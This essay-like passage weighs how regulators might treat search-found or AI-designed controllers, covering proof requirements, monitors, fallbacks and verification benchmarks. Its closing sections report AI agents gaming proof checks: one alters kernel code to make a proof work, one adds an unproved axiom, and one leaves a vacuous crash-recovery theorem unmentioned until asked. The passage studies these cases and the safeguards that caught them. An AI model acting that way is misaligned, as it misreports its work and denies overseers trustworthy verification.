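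Three of the twelve designs went wrong: the tone discriminator, some of the GPU programs and the ACAS Xu networks. In each case the evidence covered less than the job required. All twelve designs came from search, training or both, so their origin does not distinguish the three failures from the rest.

### Refusing designs that a search produced

There are serious arguments for restricting designs based on their origin. A search tends to select flaws that its tests miss, while an engineer's mistakes don't tend to be the ones that tests miss. Few regulators have the staff to audit every evaluator, but any of them can ask how a developer made a design. And where search offers little benefit, as with a reactor trip circuit, a ban would give up almost nothing.

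Neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 contains such a ban. The European Cockpit Association's objection to black boxes comes closer, but it applies to any design that nobody can understand, whoever made it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes libraries of curated software modules, with the contracts of selected modules formally verified. This rule concerns who vouches for a module, so a routine found by search might still qualify.

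A strict ban would give some odd results. It would exclude CryptOpt's proven routines but allow handwritten assembly that has no proof. It would exclude ACAS X in favour of TCAS, which did worse in the developers' simulations. It would also allow Darlington's original shutdown software, because people wrote it, even though many of the design documents did not exist.

The ban would be hard to enforce. Google's scheduling rule is three lines long, and nobody could tell from reading it that a search had found it. An engineer could copy it into a design document and give a sensible reason for each term. A plant operator who buys a finished controller may not know how its maker produced the code. The ban would therefore mainly restrict developers who are honest about using search, since others could hide it.

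A milder rule, requiring developers to disclose that a search produced the design, would still be useful. A reviewer who knows that the search tried a million candidates can see that passing the search's own tests is weak evidence of safety, and can ask for new tests. Developers could still conceal a search, but they would have less reason to, since admitting it would not disqualify the design.

### Demanding a proof

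In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a very strict limit by evidence. They want the software that controls critical infrastructure to carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and the hardware to refuse any program without one. The rule allows designs found by search, and their plan starts with AI discovering algorithms and then turning them into proven code. People would control the specification, with help from AI. They expect the final program will usually not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify easily.

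Suppose two valves on a gas line must never be open at the same time. A search finds an efficient control program, and an AI writes a proof that no sequence of sensor readings can make the program command both valves open. The plant's computer checks the proof before it loads the program. The operator doesn't have to trust the search or the AI, or understand the program.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to the physical surroundings. Its approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. For the gas line, the model would include how long the valves take to close and how often they stick. The result might be a bound on a probability, for example that both valves are open less than once in 100,000 years.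 The approach allows such bounds as well as absolute proofs.

They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders achieved that without machine-checked proofs, so the figures are better evidence for good models than for formal proof.

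Critics object that a proof covers only a symbolic model of a machine. The proof about the gas line covers the computer's commands, but a valve can jam open even when the computer sends the command to close. Engineers can add jamming to the model, but then they have to consider ice, corrosion and a technician who swaps two wires, and it isn't obvious where to stop. A circuit diagram treats the power supply as if it never fails, but a model of every atom in it would be impossible to analyse. Even with a perfect model, an inspector would have to establish that the machine in the plant is the one the proof describes.

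Supporters reply that engineers already rely on models whose limits they know, and most bridges stand for a very long time. Engineers could write their existing design rules in a formal language and have a computer check that each new design follows them, so nobody would have to take an expert's word for it. They would set an upper limit on the probability of physical failures instead of claiming to rule them out. Supporters also expect attackers to use AI to search for rare inputs that testing missed, and only a proof can cover every input.

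The reply is convincing for software and well-understood structures, but it has a weakness when applied to search. Design rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and fell anyway. A search has no such aim, but one that rewards low weight will favour designs that the rules only just allow, where the rules are least tested. Similarly, if a circuit's specification did not mention faults, the search would remove the backup copies. Rules written for human designers may therefore need tightening before they can serve as a specification for a search.

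*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind the British research programme Dalrymple leads, requires teams of people to audit its mathematical models. It suggests balancing an electricity grid as one demonstration. Experts in the field must be able to read the models, which is a demanding condition for something as complicated as a grid.

A rule that accepted only proof would also have excluded the ST5 antenna and ACAS X, since nobody proved either safe. A more practical limit by evidence would match the kind of evidence to the design: measurements for the antenna, equivalence proofs for arithmetic circuits, and simulation, flight tests and independent review for ACAS X. Under this rule, Thompson's circuit would fail when tested at other temperatures, Sakana's faulty programs would fail new tests, and the ACAS Xu networks would fail when a reviewer checked a whole encounter instead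 of a single decision.

### What the proofs did not cover

A system with a machine-checked proof can still contain bugs, which limits how much a regulator can rely on the proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

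| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read would return a whole request, and crashed when it returned part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two of the bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs |

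The second example would matter a great deal in a power grid. If a network duplicated the message "raise output by 10 megawatts" and the system acted on it twice, output would rise by 20 megawatts. The proof would still be valid, because the specification never required the system to act on each message only once.

*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes these as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs. That is a little harsh, since 11 of the 16 were in ordinary code that no proof covered.

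Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. The proofs had therefore removed a kind of error that is otherwise common. The remaining bugs were concentrated in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and a testing toolkit aimed at those components could detect 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests testing a proven design at the edges of the proof, which are its specification and the places where the program interacts with the network and sensors. MTU tested around CompCert in much the same way.

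### Restricting the job instead of the design

A limit by role requires no proof or explanation of the complex design. It can also protect against mistakes that nobody thought to specify, as long as the monitor's own limits are right. The nuclear regulators come close to this rule when they say that AI in their highest-risk region must either work properly or have more robust equipment around it. Google's scheduling rule and DeepMind's cooling controller both fit the rule, because other software limits the harm each can do.

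Software can provide similar protection on a single computer. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 kernel*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help prove the correctness of a small operating system. Their proof covers unverified programs that a user runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Whatever such a program does, it cannot corrupt the kernel, the core of the operating system, or change any files except through ones it was given already open. But it can print anything on the screen, including a fake prompt, until the machine restarts.

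The theorem also does not guarantee that any program will keep making progress. Engineers at a plant that used such a kernel could be confident that a faulty optimiser would not damage the kernel, but they would need separate evidence that the fallback controller would run in time.

Some designs, such as the controller of a power grid, have no simple fallback. An adder is even harder to protect with one, because a monitor on the same chip probably uses the same adder. A strict limit by role would exclude ACAS X, because it is itself the last automatic defence against a collision. The limit would exclude TCAS for the same reason, although aircraft are much safer with either system than with neither. For these designs, a regulator has to rely on evidence about the design itself.

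### Adding no special rule

The existing standards apply to every design, regardless of who or what produced it. Aviation matches the evidence it requires to the effect of a failure, and that principle works without a special category for search-discovered designs. Britain's nuclear regulator found no fundamental conflict between its law and the two uses of AI it examined.

Refusing a better design can also reduce safety. Of 1,000 encounters that would end in a near-collision if neither aircraft had a warning system, about 36 would still do so with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, according to the developers' own simulations. A rule that kept TCAS in service because a computer had optimised its replacement would therefore lead to about 21 more near-collisions. In other cases the loss is financial, such as the 0.7% of computing capacity that Google recovered.

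However, the current standards have gaps that mattered less when people wrote every design. DO-178C has no objective that covers how many candidates failed before one passed, and a single test can achieve full structural coverage of a neural network. A good reviewer would notice both problems, but a requirement would be much more reliable. Certification is also based mainly on the design as it stands on one day, although an operator may have to use it for 40 years.

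### Repair, investigation and copied flaws

Suppose a flight-control routine limits the nose-up command to 15 degrees, and engineers later learn that the wing stalls at 14. If the routine is a readable formula, they can change one number and check the effects, but if it is a neural network, they have to retrain it, which may also change its behaviour at 8 degrees.

Repair does not always require understanding, though. Nobody needs to edit CryptOpt's output by hand. If it runs slowly on a new processor, engineers can run the search again and check the new program against the same specification. This works because the specification is complete. Where it is incomplete, a new search can introduce new faults in places the specification does not cover, and the old design's service record no longer applies. Replacing a controller that has run at 100 plants for ten years without a failure means losing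 about 8.8 million hours of experience, enough to support a claim of one failure in 2.9 million hours.

Accident investigators have a similar problem. After reproducing a wrong output, they need to know which other inputs would cause the same failure, which requires at least a partial explanation. Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation of the evolved circuit was enough to rule out one dangerous kind of failure. An investigator might find a similar explanation for a neural network, but nobody could guarantee that before the accident.

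A proof can make an investigation easier even when the design is unreadable. If a proven routine was running when a plant failed, the investigator can set aside errors in its logic and check the proof's assumptions about the inputs, the hardware, the connecting code and the specification. Of the 16 bugs Fonseca and colleagues found, 13 were in connecting code and specifications.

Copying one design across many sites raises a different concern, that all the copies could fail at once. Suppose 100 substations use 100 unrelated controllers, and each has a 1% chance of mishandling a certain kind of storm. On average one will fail in such a storm, which the grid may well survive, and the chance that more than five fail together is about 1 in 2,000. If all 100 use the same controller, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every substation fails in the same storm, which the grid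 is unlikely to survive.

This is true of any popular product, including one that people designed. Sharing a design can also make it safer. Because ACAS X uses one shared table, experts could examine it very thoroughly, and a correction can benefit every aircraft. But when nobody understands a widely copied design, nobody can predict which storm will expose its flaws. Search may add to the problem if one winning program replaces many local ones. The strongest reason to doubt that existing standards are enough is that certifying one controller reveals little about the risk of installing it everywhere.

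### Can proof keep pace with search?

Until recently, requiring proof would have excluded nearly all software, because proofs took experts years to write. AI has changed this quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how often language models could write a program with a proof that it met a given specification. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

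*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 divide a proof among themselves. A task counts as resolved when the system proves or disproves the statement.

| Test | Earlier result | Ganguly and colleagues' system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA, 189 tasks about short programs | 4.9% proved, in 2025 | 100% resolved |
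| NTP4VC, 600 conditions from industrial verification | At most 3% proved, in 2026 | 99.5% resolved |
| 2,000 new statements about Rust programs | – | 52.7% proved, with 30 minutes for each |

The new statements are harder because they concern realistic code, with numbers that can overflow and lists that the program changes as it runs. The success rate fell to 31% for explicit contracts, which state what a program needs and what it guarantees. A safety reviewer would want something close to these contracts.

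Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 43 software projects with specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs within 90 minutes. The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and completed 27 projects. With about 63 specifications per project, it would have completed roughly one project in 5,000 if its failures had been random. Instead, they were concentrated in a few difficult projects, where the agent never found the general facts that many of the proofs depended on.

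In five cases the agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. A search for speed instead favours fast code, which is often hard to prove correct. A developer who also wants a proof may have to give up some of the speed that made search attractive.

The proof of the xv6 kernel gives an idea of what is possible at a larger scale. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof, written mostly by AI agents, has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. It also required a lot of expert work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the approach and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Changing a specification was the slowest part because one change could affect many existing proofs.

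AI is also finding errors in systems that people wrote. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes formal models of existing software and checks them. The paper reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The tool's developers had reported 89 of the bugs, and the systems' maintainers had confirmed 68.

Engineers only have to prove that the design the search selects is correct, so verification can be slower than the search as a whole. It can already keep up for a short routine with a trusted reference. For several thousand lines of code, a proof may take months, which is acceptable for a reactor but not for a controller that its owner wants to update every week. For physical behaviour, the bottleneck is the specification, so faster proofs help little.

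### Letting one AI design and check

If the same AI writes a design and its proof, a regulator might worry that the AI will repeat its mistakes or cheat. A separate proof checker will reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but the AI can still get a worthless proof accepted by changing what the proof is about.

This happened during the xv6 project. One agent could not prove a claim about how the kernel creates files because the kernel contained a bug, so it altered the kernel's code to make the proof work. On another attempt, an agent added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the altered code because the agent could not change the official copy, and they caught the added axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom.

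A third problem, harder to see, was that the theorem about recovery from a crash assumed the computer always restarted with a fresh disk instead of the disk as the crash had left it, so it proved nothing useful. An agent had recorded this in a long design document but did not raise it until the researchers asked whether the work was finished. In *Vero*, the benchmark's safeguards rejected 14% of the best agent's unproved specifications as attempts to cheat.

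Ganguly and colleagues guard against these problems by having a separate agent write each statement before the prover receives it. Their system then freezes the statement, and the final check allows only approved axioms. With those protections, it makes little difference whether one model writes both the code and the proof.

The specification can still be wrong or nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the method's programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. For these, the verifier had established lesser facts, such as that the program would finish. The researchers' own system always ties the proof to a written specification, yet on two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden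 tests.

Keeping the specification under human control, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, is sensible but not sufficient. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

One remedy is to test the specification as well as the program. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. But if a reviewer tests the specification with the list 5, 3, 7 and the wrong answer 0, the specification will accept that answer, and the reviewer will know that the proof doesn't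 show the program is correct. A reviewer can test a specification with thousands of wrong answers in this way without understanding the program or its proof.
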